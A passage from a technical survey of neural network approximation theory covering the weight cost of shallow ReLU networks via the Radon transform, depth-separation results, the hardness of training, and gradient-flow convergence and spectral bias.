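To see where the formula comes from, let p(b) be the density of units ReLU(x − b), which face right, and q(b) the density of units ReLU(b − x), which face left. Both kinds increase the slope by 1 at their threshold, so f″ = p + q. Far to the right only the right-facing units are active, and far to the left only the others, which gives f′(−∞) + f′(∞) = ∫(p − q) db. The total weight is

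∫ (|p| + |q|) db = ∫ max(|p + q|, |p − q|) db,

so it is at least as large as either term in the formula. The function f fixes p + q at every threshold but only the integral of p − q. If the required integral is no larger in absolute value than ∫|f″|, we can choose p − q proportional to |f″|, so that |p − q| never exceeds |p + q|, and the total weight is ∫|f″|. If it is larger, we choose p − q with a constant sign and at least as large as |f″| everywhere, and the total weight is |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)|.

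Representing |x| requires a total weight of 2, although its slope never exceeds 1. A triangular hat of height 1 and half-width 1 has slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0, so its slope changes add up to a total weight of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The straight line x has zero second derivative but still requires a total weight of 2, because it takes two units, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Representing √x exactly on [0,1] takes infinite total weight with ReLU units, because its slope is infinite at zero. With step units, a total weight of 1 is enough, since the function rises by only 1. The slope of a ReLU network is at most its total weight A. Between 0 and 16ε², √x rises by 4ε, so a network within ε of it must rise by at least 2ε there, which gives A ≥ 1/(8ε). Replacing the curve with a straight line on that interval gives a maximum error of exactly ε and a total weight of about 1/(2ε). For an error of 0.01, the necessary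 total weight is therefore between 12.5 and 50.

### The Radon formula for the cost

With several inputs, integration by parts gave the density k = ∂_t²h, where h is the filtered Radon transform of f. Ongie and colleagues prove that no other density is cheaper:

> cost of f = ∫∫ |k(ω, t)| dt dω = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) · ∫∫ |∂_t^(d+1) Rf(ω, t)| dt dω.

The version with the derivative applies to odd d and requires f and its (d + 1)/2-fold Laplacian to be integrable. For even d, the filter again includes the Hilbert transform.

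The proof applies the Laplacian Δ to the network. A ReLU unit is linear on both sides of its crease, so its Laplacian is concentrated on the hyperplane ω·x = t. Adding up all units gives

Δf(x) = ∫ k(ω, ω·x) dω,

which is the backprojection of the density. Backprojection removes any part of a density that takes opposite values at (ω, t) and (−ω, −t). The function f determines the rest uniquely, and the rest is k. As with step units, symmetry implies that adding such a part cannot reduce the total weight.

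The network may use a linear term v·x, which the formula does not count. This makes no difference for integrable functions, but it does for others. The function |x_1| + x_2 needs a total weight of 2 with an uncounted linear term and 4 without one, so the maximum in the one-input formula does not carry over to several inputs.

For a radially symmetric function f(x) = g(|x|) in three dimensions, the cost becomes

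2 ∫_0^∞ |r g‴(r) + 3g″(r)| dr.

For the Gaussian exp(−a²|x|²/2), this again gives about 7.02a, so the ReLU density we found for it has the smallest possible total weight.

### Bumps and smooth functions

Narrowing a function by a factor ε, from f(x) to f(x/ε), multiplies the weight norm needed to represent it by 1/ε. Ongie and colleagues consider this desirable in learning, because otherwise the fit with the smallest weight norm could be a narrow spike at every data point.

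They calculate the total weight needed to represent the bump (1 − |x|²)² in three dimensions, cut off to zero outside the unit ball. It is about 46.3, or 46.3/ε if the bump is shrunk to radius ε. The Gaussian with the same height and the same curvature at its peak has a = 2 and needs only 14.0. About a third of the bump's total weight comes from its edge, where the second derivative jumps from 8 to 0.

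The same bump has infinite cost in five dimensions. For odd d ≥ 3, the bump (1 − |x|²)^p has finite cost exactly when p ≥ (d + 1)/2, so it must join the surrounding zero region more smoothly as d grows. With p = (d + 1)/2 + 2, the cost lies between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5), or between 10,706 and 21,412 for d = 101. The bump exp(−1/(1 − |x|²)), again cut off at radius 1, has derivatives of every order, so its cost is finite in every odd dimension d ≥ 3.

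More generally, for odd d, the cost is finite if f and its derivatives up to order d + 1 are integrable over the whole space. On a ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the last section requires only that f and its derivatives up to order (d + 3)/2 be square-integrable. For d = 11, this means derivatives up to order 7 instead of 12.

### Piecewise linear functions

Two-layer ReLU networks can approximate the pyramid max(1 − |x_1| − |x_2|, 0) in the plane arbitrarily well only if their weight norm grows without bound, even though the pyramid, like every finite ReLU network, is piecewise linear. A network with two hidden layers represents it exactly, with small weights. Ongie and colleagues proved that the weight norm must also grow without bound for almost all piecewise linear functions that vanish outside a bounded region, when d ≥ 2. They conjectured that a continuous piecewise linear function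 can be approximated arbitrarily well with a bounded weight norm only if some finite two-layer network equals it.

McCarty (2023), in *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture for functions with finitely many pieces. In two or more dimensions, a finite two-layer network that vanishes outside a bounded region must be zero everywhere, so representing any other piecewise linear function that has finitely many pieces and vanishes outside a bounded region would require weights of infinite total size.

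The pyramid cannot be represented with finite total weight because its creases end at corners. When the total weight is finite, only a point mass in the density, which is an ordinary unit, can produce a sharp crease, and that crease runs along an entire hyperplane with constant strength. A second unit that cancelled the crease beyond a corner would also cancel it along the pyramid's edge. In one dimension a crease is a single point, so this problem does not arise, and the triangular hat needs a total weight of only 4.

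The universal approximation theorem still applies to the pyramid, so networks can approximate it as closely as we like. But their total weight must tend to infinity as the error tends to zero.

### A lower bound for functions with bounded slope

Barron space is the set of functions that infinitely wide networks can represent with finite total weight. For the ReLU, this total usually includes the biases and is the sum of |a_k|(|w_k| + |b_k|). The space is named after Andrew Barron, whose Fourier constant C_f gives only an upper bound on the weight. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) points out that C_f is infinite for any function with a crease, even a single ReLU unit.

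They also prove that functions with bounded slope can require a very large total weight to approximate. The proof compares a function's exact integral over the cube [0,1]^d with its mean over n sample points. For a network of total weight A, the difference is at most A times the largest difference for a single unit. For some set of n points, the difference is at most of order 1/√n for every unit, so it is at most of order A/√n for the network.

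Now let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of these n points. This function has slope at most 1 and is zero at every sample point. Its integral is at least of order n^(−1/d), because n small balls cannot cover most of the cube unless their radius is of that order. If a network is within ε of f everywhere, then for some constants c and C

c n^(−1/d) ≤ 2ε + CA/√n.

We can choose n so that the last term is half of the left-hand side, which makes n of order A^(2d/(d−2)). For d > 2, the error is therefore at least of order

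A^(−2/(d−2)).

With 102 inputs the exponent is 1/50, so halving the error at this rate takes 2^50 (about 10^15) times as much total weight. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the same contrast between the sampling errors n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/d) in learning, where the sample points are the training data.

The function f in this argument changes with A. For d > 4, E and Wojtowytsch combine infinitely many such functions, at widely separated scales, into a single function with bounded slope. For every exponent γ > 2/(d − 2), the error in approximating this function exceeds A^(−γ) for a sequence of total weights A that tends to infinity. Between those values of A the error may be smaller. The worst-case bound extends to the mean-square error and to networks with more hidden layers, but the proof does not give an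 explicit formula for a function that is hard to approximate.

### Matching upper bounds

The smoothing argument from the last section also tells us how much weight is enough. Suppose that f has s bounded derivatives, with s < (d + 3)/2. Smoothing over a distance δ costs an error of about δ^s and leaves a function with a total weight of about δ^(s−(d+3)/2). Eliminating δ gives an error of order

A^(−2s/(d+3−2s)).

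Yang and Zhou prove this rate in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023). For functions with bounded slope, s = 1 and the exponent is 2/(d + 1). For the pyramid in the plane, d = 2, so reducing the error tenfold takes at most about 32 times the weight.

The results on width imply that the exponent cannot be improved. Any function of total weight A lies within order A·N^(−(d+3)/(2d)) of some ReLU network of width N, while some function with bounded slope is at least order (N log N)^(−1/d) away from every network of that width. The first distance is smaller than the second when N is a little larger than A^(2d/(d+1)), so approximating that bounded-slope function with total weight A leaves an error of at least order A^(−2/(d+1)), apart from logarithms. With 102 inputs, halving the error takes about 2^51.5 times the weight, roughly three times E and Wojtowytsch's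 figure.

### Limits on weight and width together

If a network has both limited width N and limited total weight A, Yang and Zhou's error is of the order of the larger of N^(−s/d) and A^(−2s/(d+3−2s)). With nine inputs and two bounded derivatives, halving the error takes about 23 times as many units but only 4 times the total weight. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms for approximations*, require the network to match the first derivatives of f as well. Their bound is of the order of the larger of

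N^(−(s−1)/d) and A^(−2(s−1)/(d+3−2s)),

for whole numbers s from 2 up to, but not including, (d + 3)/2. In the same example, halving this error takes 512 times as many units and 16 times the total weight.

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, extend upper and lower bounds of this kind from deep ReLU networks to other activations. They limit the product of the layers' weight norms, which also limits how fast the output can change with the input. Such limits can exclude very simple functions. The paper cites a result by Huster and colleagues that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints cannot approximate |x|. Under the one-input formula, |x| needs a total weight of 2 even though its slope is only ±1, so two-layer networks with total weight 1 cannot approximate it arbitrarily closely.

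We might allow a larger output weight for a unit whose crease cuts off a small cap at the edge of the input region, because such a unit contributes little to the output. In *Boundary Geometry Determines Optimal Shallow ReLU Approximation under Weighted Coefficient Constraints*, Yang and Shi (2026) multiply each |a_k| by the height of the cap and by a power η of its share of the volume, and then limit the sum. With the ordinary limit on the sum of the |a_k|, the best possible mean-square error in three dimensions is of order 1/N on every convex region, apart from possible logarithms. With η = 2/5, the exponent of 1/N is still 1 on a cube, but it falls to 4/5 on a circular cylinder and 7/10 on a ball. A ball is curved everywhere, so many more separate small caps fit in it than in a cube, and the relaxed limit allows the target to have large weights on all of them.

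## When does a second hidden layer make approximation much cheaper?

One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function, but the universal approximation theorem does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights. A second hidden layer is useful if it reaches the same precision with far fewer units or much smaller weights. According to Berzal, Funahashi suggested in 1989 that researchers study whether extra layers could reduce the number of units or connections.

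A network with two hidden layers computes

g(x) = Σ_i u_i σ(Σ_j v_ij σ(w_j·x − b_j) − c_i),

plus a constant. Each unit in the second hidden layer applies σ to the output of a two-layer network, so the whole network can compose functions as well as add them.

A second hidden layer makes radial functions easy to approximate. Suppose that f(x) = p(|x|²), where p is a function of one variable. In the first hidden layer, a separate group of one-input units can approximate x_i² for each coordinate, and the sum of the d groups is close to |x|². The second hidden layer then only has to approximate p. With one hidden layer, we have to build f from ridge functions, each of which varies in a single direction.

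### A radial function that needs exponentially many units

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that the difference can be exponential:

> For every sufficiently large d, there are a function f on R^d and a probability distribution of inputs such that a network with two hidden layers and width of order d^(19/4) computes f exactly, but every network with one hidden layer and at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c under that distribution. The constant c > 0 does not depend on d.

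The lower bound holds for weights of any size and for every activation that grows at most polynomially. It holds even if each hidden unit has its own activation, chosen to suit f.

The proof starts from the Fourier transform of a ridge function r(ω·x). The function varies only in direction ω, so its transform is concentrated on the line through the origin in that direction. The transform of a network g of width N therefore lies on at most N lines.

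Eldan and Shamir choose the input distribution so that these lines become tubes. Let φ be a function whose Fourier transform is constant on a ball of radius R and zero outside it, scaled so that φ² is a probability density. If the inputs have this density, the mean squared error is

∫ (f − g)² φ² dx = ∫ (fφ − gφ)² dx,

which is proportional to the squared distance between the transforms of fφ and gφ. Multiplying g by φ spreads each point of its transform over a ball of radius R. The transform of gφ is therefore zero outside N tubes of radius R around the lines.

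In high dimensions, a tube covers very little of a large sphere. On the sphere of radius 2R, the tube contains only the points whose direction is within 30° of the line. These points make up 13% of the sphere for d = 3, 0.06% for d = 10 and about 1.5·10^(−29)% for d = 100. On larger spheres, the fraction is even smaller.

Suppose that f is radial and that a fixed share of the energy of fφ (the integral of its squared transform) lies beyond radius 2R. The transform of fφ is also radial, so its energy is spread evenly over each sphere. The network cannot match the energy outside its tubes. For d = 100, even 10^30 units leave at least 85% of the energy beyond 2R unmatched.

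The remaining step is to find a bounded radial function with enough energy at high frequencies. Eldan and Shamir add up about d² thin concentric shells, each with height 1 or −1, leaving out those where φ is close to zero. After each shell is multiplied by φ, at least a quarter of its energy lies at frequencies beyond 2R. The high frequencies of different shells could cancel in the sum. But if the signs are random, the cross terms average to zero, so at least one choice of signs preserves the total high-frequency energy. The second hidden layer can produce these shells from |x|² if steep ramps replace the jumps.

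*Depth separation beyond radial functions* (2021) applies the tube argument to non-radial functions that oscillate in a different direction in each of the 2^d regions separated by the coordinate hyperplanes.

### A simpler example on two spheres

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, gives an explicit function with a much shorter proof. The input consists of two unit vectors x and y in R^d, drawn uniformly and independently, and the target is

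F(x, y) = sin(πd³ x·y).

Since both vectors have length one,

x·y = ½ Σ_i (x_i + y_i)² − 1.

The first hidden layer can again approximate squares, and the second can approximate the sine. Daniely shows that a ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 16πd⁵/ε can achieve a uniform error of at most ε, with no weight above 2πd³.

The proof that one hidden layer needs far more neurons uses spherical harmonics, which play the role of sines and cosines on a sphere, with degree corresponding to frequency. The sine in F oscillates too fast for polynomials of degree below d² to approximate it well, so a fixed share of its mean square comes from harmonics of degree d² or more. For d = 100, there are about 3.4·10^238 independent harmonics of degree d² = 10,000, and F depends on all of them equally.

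A hidden unit depends on x and y only through v·x and v′·y, for two fixed vectors v and v′. Daniely proves that the unit's correlation with the high-degree part of F is at most 1/√M, where M is the number of harmonics of degree d². For d = 100, this bound is about 5·10^(−120), so a sum of many such units can approximate F only if their output weights are very large. With ReLU units and inner weight vectors of length one, Daniely's inequality implies that a mean squared error below 0.01 requires a total output weight of more than 10^117, however wide the network is.

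Daniely assumes that no weight exceeds 2^d, which turns this into a bound on the width. The number of units in a single hidden layer must grow at least as fast as 2^(cd log d) for some c > 0. For d = 100, at least 10^55 units are necessary. With two hidden layers, a width of about 5·10^12 is enough for a uniform error of 0.1.

Eldan and Shamir need no limit on the weights, but their input distribution extends over all of R^d. Daniely uses bounded inputs but has to limit the weights.

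### Radial functions with bounded slope

The slope of Daniely's function reaches about three million for d = 100. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, therefore asked whether networks with one hidden layer still need to be very wide to approximate radial functions with slope at most 1 on the unit ball. They found that the width can be polynomial in d for any fixed error ε, or polynomial in 1/ε for any fixed d, but not in general polynomial in both.

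For smooth activations such as the logistic function, the number of units needed to approximate a radial function f(x) = p(|x|) to within a fixed error grows at most polynomially with the dimension d, if p has slope at most 1. Take an error of 0.1. By a classical theorem of Jackson, some polynomial of degree 14 that contains only even powers is within 0.1 of p on [0,1]. Even powers of |x| are polynomials in the coordinates, so f is within 0.1 of a polynomial in d variables whose degree is 14 for every d. As we saw, (d + 14 choose 14) units can approximate any such polynomial to any precision.

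This number grows only polynomially with d, but it is already about 3·10^17 for d = 100. Safran and colleagues' theorem also covers the ReLU and other standard activations, with a width of at most

exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε))).

The construction builds |x|², |x|⁴ and so on from exponential units e^(w·x) with random directions w. The average of these units over w depends only on |x|. The construction then replaces the exponentials with units of the desired activation.

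For the negative result, they rescale Daniely's example to

f(x) = sin(2πd³|x|²)/(2πd³),

which has slope at most 2. If the weights are at most about 2^d/(πd³), a uniform error of about 1/(23,000d³) requires at least 2^(cd log d) units. But f itself is never larger than 1/(2πd³), so for any fixed ε the zero function is good enough once d is large.

Approximating the cone max(1 − |x|, 0) to an error of order d^(−6) also requires exponentially many units for a suitable distribution on all of R^d, even with no limit on the size of the weights. However, the results on what a manageable number of units can approximate apply only to radial functions.

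### Separation by weight

We can also compare the two kinds of network by the size of their weights. As we saw, the pyramid in the plane has infinite representational cost with one hidden layer, but a network with two represents it exactly. That network is

max(1 − |x_1| − |x_2|, 0) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(−x_1) − ReLU(x_2) − ReLU(−x_2)).

The right-hand side is a network with four units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, and all its non-zero parameters are 1 or −1. Ongie and colleagues call this separation qualitative, because a network with only one hidden layer cannot represent the function with any finite total weight.

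The infinite cost applies to approximation to arbitrary precision, so it doesn't show how the cost of a fixed precision grows with d. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) study this growth in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* by turning bounds on width into bounds on the size of the weights. They define the cost R as the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, divided by the number of layers, including the output layer. A sampling argument like Barron's shows that any ReLU network with one hidden layer and cost R is within a root-mean-square error ε of another such network that has about 3R²/ε² units and at most twice the cost.

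A function that requires exponentially many units therefore also has exponential cost. For Daniely's function, the cost is at least 2^(cd log d) with one hidden layer, even for a fixed precision, but polynomial in d and 1/ε with two.

Parkinson and colleagues then show that this affects how many examples a network needs to learn a function. They consider methods that choose a network of unlimited width by balancing its error on the training examples against the size of its weights. The function to be learned is a sawtooth function of x·y, similar to Daniely's sine. With one hidden layer and fewer than 2^(cd) examples, the expected mean squared error on new inputs is at least 0.0001, whatever balance the method uses.

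A network with one hidden layer can fit n examples exactly at a cost of order n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is only slightly more than n for large d. The method never selects a network with a higher cost, because it could not fit the examples any better. Every good approximation of the target has a cost exponential in d, so the method cannot select one unless n is also exponential in d.

With two hidden layers, on the order of d^15/ε² examples are enough to reach a mean squared error of ε with high probability. This number is polynomial but very large, since d^15 is 10^30 for d = 100. Parkinson and colleagues consider the bound loose.

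They also prove that, for inputs drawn uniformly from the two spheres, whatever these methods can learn from polynomially many examples with one hidden layer, they can also learn from polynomially many with two. The theorems assume that the method finds the network it searches for, and don't address how training would find it.

### A fixed number of units for every function

Maiorov and Pinkus found an activation for which two hidden layers of fixed width can approximate every continuous function on the cube [0,1]^d to any precision. One hidden layer of fixed width cannot do this for d ≥ 2, because the width bounds for sums of ridge functions hold for every activation. According to *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020), the activation is analytic, strictly increasing and sigmoidal, like the logistic function.

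The construction uses Kolmogorov's superposition theorem of 1957. Every continuous function on the cube has the form

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p)),

where p runs from 1 to d and q from 1 to 2d + 1. All the functions on the right have one variable, and only the Φ_q depend on f. Like the one-input activation built from a list of polynomials, Maiorov and Pinkus's activation stores a dense list of functions, so a few units can approximate any Φ_q or φ_qp. *Deep Network Approximation* (2021) points out that their activation has no closed form and that no efficient algorithm is known for computing it. Guliyev and Ismailov (2021), in *Approximation capability of two hidden layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights*, later constructed a computable one that is smooth and almost increasing.

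Guliyev and Ismailov give the size of Maiorov and Pinkus's network as 3d units in the first hidden layer and 6d + 3 in the second. In their formula, however, each second-layer unit has its own 3d first-layer units. For d = 10, an ordinary layered network would therefore have up to 1,890 units in the first hidden layer and 63 in the second, with 22,806 parameters.

Even so, the number of units is a poor measure of how much storage this network needs. The earlier count of peaks and dips also applies here, with 49^10 small cubes in place of 49 intervals. For the network to come within 0.01 of every function of ten inputs with slope at most 1, its parameters must together contain at least 49^10 bits, or about 8·10^16, which averages more than three trillion bits per parameter.

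## Does training find the networks that the theorem promises?

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a good network exists but gives no way to find it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes that approximation theory describes "what can be represented before training is considered". To build a network by Radon inversion, we need the integrals of f over all hyperplanes. Training starts from the values of f at n sample points, and if these are random, a typical hyperplane contains none of them. We could average over thin slabs instead, but the filter in the inversion formula would amplify the sampling noise.

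In practice, we start from random weights and use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the mean squared error fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps. More than one network can fit the same samples exactly. E and colleagues cite Cooper's result that, when a network has more parameters than there are samples, the exact fits form a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of samples.

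### Fitting a small network can be intractable

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden step units and a step output unit. They proved that deciding whether any weights make it label all the training examples correctly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does this in polynomial time.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the output unit fires only when both hidden units do, so that the positive examples must lie in two half-spaces at once. Take d elements and a list of subsets, and ask whether we can split the elements into two groups so that no subset lies entirely in one group. This problem is NP-complete, and we can turn it into training data with d inputs:

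- The origin is a positive example.
- For each element i, the unit vector e_i is a negative example.
- For each subset, the sum of its unit vectors is a positive example.

Suppose that the half-spaces w·x ≤ b and w′·x ≤ b′ fit these data. Each e_i violates at least one inequality. The first group consists of every i for which e_i violates the first inequality, and the second group consists of the rest. Since the origin satisfies both inequalities, b and b′ are at least 0. If a subset lay entirely in the first group, each of its weights w_i would exceed b, and so would their sum, which would put a positive example outside the first half-space. The same argument applies to the second group, so every subset contains members of both groups. Conversely, if such a split exists, the first half-space can have weight 1 on the first group, weight −d on the second, and threshold ½. The second half-space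 can use the same values with the groups exchanged. Blum and Rivest added a few inputs and examples to cover every possible output unit.

For the ReLU, Goel, Klivans, Manurangsi and Reichman proved in 2020 that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even with a single unit. If one unit can fit the data exactly, the fit is easy to find, because linear programming can solve the conditions w·x − b = y where y > 0 and w·x − b ≤ 0 where y = 0. With two or more units, the problem is NP-hard even when some network of the same size fits the data exactly. Building the network one unit at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty, because finding the best next unit is also NP-hard for activations such as the ReLU, as Chizat and Bach point out in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018).

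These theorems concern worst-case data with a growing number of inputs, and they depend on fixing the width in advance. With d hidden units instead of two, Blum and Rivest's data are easy to fit. Let hidden unit i fire when x_i exceeds the sum of the other coordinates by more than ½. If every subset has at least two elements, the only example where this happens is e_i. Let the output unit fire when no hidden unit does. More generally, we can fit any n distinct examples by choosing a direction in which their projections differ and building a staircase function along it from n − 1 step units and a constant. The hardness results therefore do not rule out successful training of wide networks.

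### Global convergence at infinite width

Chizat and Bach study gradient flow in the limit of infinite width. They write the network as an average,

g(x) = (1/N) Σ_k a_k σ(w_k·x − b_k),

which is known as mean-field scaling. As N grows, a probability distribution over the parameters (a, w, b) replaces the list of units. The network depends linearly on this distribution, so the mean squared error is a convex function of it. However, convexity alone doesn't guarantee success, because gradient flow can only move the existing units continuously. It cannot remove a unit from one place and insert it at another.

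To see what could go wrong, let e = f − g be the current error, and define

C(w, b) = E[e(x) σ(w·x − b)],

where E is the average over the inputs. Inserting a small amount of the unit (a, w, b) reduces the squared error at a rate proportional to aC(w, b). Gradient flow moves each existing unit so as to increase this product, and it stops when no existing unit can improve. A global minimum requires more. No unit at all may be able to help, including those that the network lacks, so C must be zero everywhere. The error, weighted by the input distribution, is then an invisible measure in the sense of Cybenko's proof. For a universal activation and inputs in a compact set, e is therefore zero wherever there are inputs.

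A flow that stops too early is thus missing some useful unit. For example, if all units start with the same parameters, they receive the same gradient and stay identical, so even an infinitely wide network can produce only multiples of one unit. For the ReLU, Chizat and Bach exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that the initial distribution include units in every direction of the parameter space. The flow preserves this property.

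They also require the units to be homogeneous. Multiplying a, w and b by λ > 0 multiplies a ReLU unit's output by λ². If a useful direction exists, units close to it grow, which carries the flow away from the point where it would otherwise stop. For sigmoids, only the output weight a provides this scaling.

Under these and some technical conditions, Chizat and Bach prove that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The errors of suitably initialised finite networks tend to the same minimum as both the width and the training time go to infinity. The theorem doesn't prove that the flow converges, and it gives neither a sufficient width nor a sufficient training time. In their simulations, networks of moderate width already behaved as predicted, and training all the weights worked far better than training only the output weights of a very large set of fixed units.

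### How long training can take

Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, show that the time can be enormous. Their argument limits how fast the weights can grow. Let M be the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the units, let R be half the mean squared error, and write τ for training time. If v is the velocity of a unit in parameter space, gradient flow reduces R at a rate equal to the average of |v|². The root-mean-square size √M can't grow faster than the root-mean-square velocity, which is the square root of the rate at which R falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

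√M(τ) ≤ √M(0) + √(τR(0)).

So M grows at most linearly, and Wojtowytsch and E use the stronger fact that M(τ)/τ tends to zero. The total weight is at most a constant times M, so its ratio to τ also tends to zero.

We have already seen that some functions with bounded slope need a huge total weight. Combining the two results gives the theorem:

> For d > 2, there is a function f with |f| ≤ 1 and slope at most 1 such that, for every γ > 4/(d − 2), the error R(τ) is greater than τ^(−γ) at arbitrarily late times.

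This holds for every width, including infinite width, and whether the gradient is computed from finitely many samples or from the exact average. With 102 inputs, the exponent is 0.04. At that rate, training must run 2^25 (about 34 million) times as long to halve the mean squared error.

The result is compatible with Chizat and Bach's theorem, which assumes that the flow converges. Here the smallest possible error is zero, but no network with finite total weight attains it, so the weights would have to grow without bound for the error to approach zero. Convex problems with one parameter can be just as slow. Under gradient flow on F(x) = x^(−0.1) for x > 0, x keeps increasing and no local minimum stops it. But F falls only like τ^(−1/21), so halving F multiplies the elapsed time by about two million.

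Wojtowytsch and E tested the prediction with 1,500 ReLU units and 20,000 samples. One target was a multiple of |x − p| − |x + p| for a fixed point p, which has finite total weight. The error for this target fell at least as fast as about τ^(−1.5) in every dimension they tried. The other target was a difference of two shifted "largest coordinate" functions, which has infinite total weight. Its error fell more slowly in higher dimensions, while the network's weight norm kept growing slowly. These results agree with the theory, although the fixed width may also have limited the accuracy for the second target.

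The theorem depends on mean-field scaling. Without the factor 1/N, a very wide network can start with such a large total weight that tiny changes to its parameters can fit the samples. Wojtowytsch and E cite proofs that the training error can then fall exponentially, even for random labels. But in that regime the network behaves as if its hidden units were fixed, so these proofs do not explain the advantage of adapting the hidden units.

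### Targets that gradients cannot detect

A network with two hidden layers can approximate Daniely's function sin(πd³ x·y) well, but we may not be able to train one to do so. Malach and colleagues argue in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if a shallow network can approximate it noticeably better than a trivial guess.

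The gradient itself shows why the two are connected. For any parameter θ of a network g, the derivative of half the mean squared error is

E[g ∂_θ g] − E[f ∂_θ g].

The target f appears only in the second term, through its correlation with ∂_θ g. In a two-layer network, the derivative with respect to an output weight is a hidden unit u. If u has mean square 1 and correlation ρ with f, then the mean squared error of the one-unit network ρu is lower than that of the zero function by ρ². If no small network improves on the zero function, all these correlations are tiny, and the output weights receive almost the same gradient as they would if the target were zero.

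In a deeper network, ∂_θ g can be much more complicated, but we can use the symmetry of the initial weights. Standard random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so training on Daniely's function F(x, y) has the same chance of success as training on F(Ux, y), where U is a random rotation. For any fixed function φ with mean square 1, the correlation between φ and the part of F(Ux, y) of degree d² or more has a root-mean-square value over all rotations of at most 1/M, where M is the number of spherical harmonics of degree d². For d = 100, this bound is about 3·10^(−239), far below any sampling noise or rounding error. In practice, the gradient and the network after the first step are the same as if the high-degree part were absent, and the same argument then applies to the next step.

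Daniely's network with two hidden layers therefore exists, but gradient descent from standard random weights will not find it.

A small network with one hidden layer can be just as hard to find. We saw that at most d step units compute the parity of d inputs equal to ±1. Each subset of the inputs has its own parity function, and these 2^d functions are orthonormal. Their squared correlations with any function φ of mean square 1 therefore sum to at most 1 and average at most 2^(−d). With 100 inputs, a typical correlation is about 10^(−15), so the gradient contains almost no information about which subset to use. Linear algebra modulo 2 can still identify the subset from slightly more than 100 random examples.

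Barron used the same kind of count to show that units chosen before the target is known are inefficient. Malach and colleagues turn this connection into an exact condition for whole classes of functions. They consider efficient algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does. Such an algorithm can learn a class at least weakly if and only if some kernel method can weakly approximate it. A kernel method is in effect a network with adjustable output weights and fixed hidden units, possibly infinitely many.

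### When gradient descent performs the inversion

In one idealised case, gradient descent does carry out the Radon inversion. Freeze the inner weights and thresholds, with the units spread evenly over all directions ω and offsets t, and train only the output density k(ω, t), starting from zero. Suppose also that the inputs cover all of space evenly. Gradient flow is then

∂k/∂τ = ∫ (f(x) − g(x)) σ(ω·x − t) dx.

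At the start g = 0, so the density begins as a multiple of the ridgelet transform of f with ρ = σ. To follow the rest of the training, take Fourier transforms. The part of the error f − g with frequency r decays like e^(−λ(r)τ), where

λ(r) = 2(2π)^(d−1) |σ̂(r)|² / r^(d−1).

One factor σ̂ comes from computing the gradient and the other from computing the network's output. The division by r^(d−1) is the blur of unfiltered backprojection. As τ → ∞, the blur disappears, and the Fourier transform of k tends to ĥ/σ̂, where h is the filtered profile from the inversion formula. This is exactly the density we found earlier by dividing by the activation's Fourier transform. (For the ReLU and other activations that don't decay, the calculation is formal unless we cut off the offsets.)

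At any finite time τ, the network contains a fraction 1 − e^(−λ(r)τ) of each frequency r, so stopping training early acts like the smooth cut-off in a CT scanner's filter. For the ReLU, λ is proportional to r^(−(d+3)), where d is the number of inputs. Doubling a wave's frequency makes it take 32 times as long to learn with two inputs and 8,192 times as long with ten. For step units, the factors are 8 and 2,048. This tendency to learn low frequencies first is called spectral bias, and Sahs and colleagues cite several experiments in which deep networks showed it too.

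With finitely many samples, many densities fit the data exactly. Training only the output weights, from zero, selects the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. Sahs and colleagues use Radon inversion to express this sum in terms of the function g that the network computes. For evenly spread units, it is proportional to

∫ |ξ|^(d−1) |ĝ(ξ)|² / |σ̂(|ξ|)|² dξ.

The factor multiplying |ĝ|² is proportional to 1/λ, so the final fit also suppresses the frequencies that are slow to learn. If the units are unevenly spread, the penalty is larger where there are fewer hyperplanes, because fewer units need larger weights to produce the same output.

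Sahs and colleagues tested the rule that gradient training selects the smallest weights, using 20,000 frozen units, 20 data points in the plane and 16 activations. They compared each trained network with the smallest-weight fit from a separate convex solver. On average over the region spanned by the data, the two differed by 1% to 7% of the function's maximum, with 5.5% for the ReLU and 3.6% for the logistic function. The experiment supports the rule but doesn't test the Radon formula, which Sahs and colleagues derive mathematically.

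In a second experiment they used the solver alone, on five functions with different frequencies. With the error function, a sigmoid whose penalty grows roughly like e^(r²), the solver could not fit any of them to the required accuracy. Cybenko's theorem covers this activation, but with frozen inner weights of length one, the solver could not compute the necessary output weights numerically.

When the inner weights are free to change, the calculation no longer applies. Sahs and colleagues show that the hyperplanes of ReLU units tend to move towards each other and can become pinned to data points. They trained networks with 200 hidden units on images of handwritten digits and found that clusters formed within the first few passes through the data. Freezing the inner weights after two passes left the training error of many networks almost unchanged. Later training may therefore resemble the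 frozen case, but with hyperplanes that already depend on the data. Zhao points out more generally that a theorem about nearly frozen features can explain convergence at large width without explaining how a network learns its features.

### Comparing trained weights with the formulas

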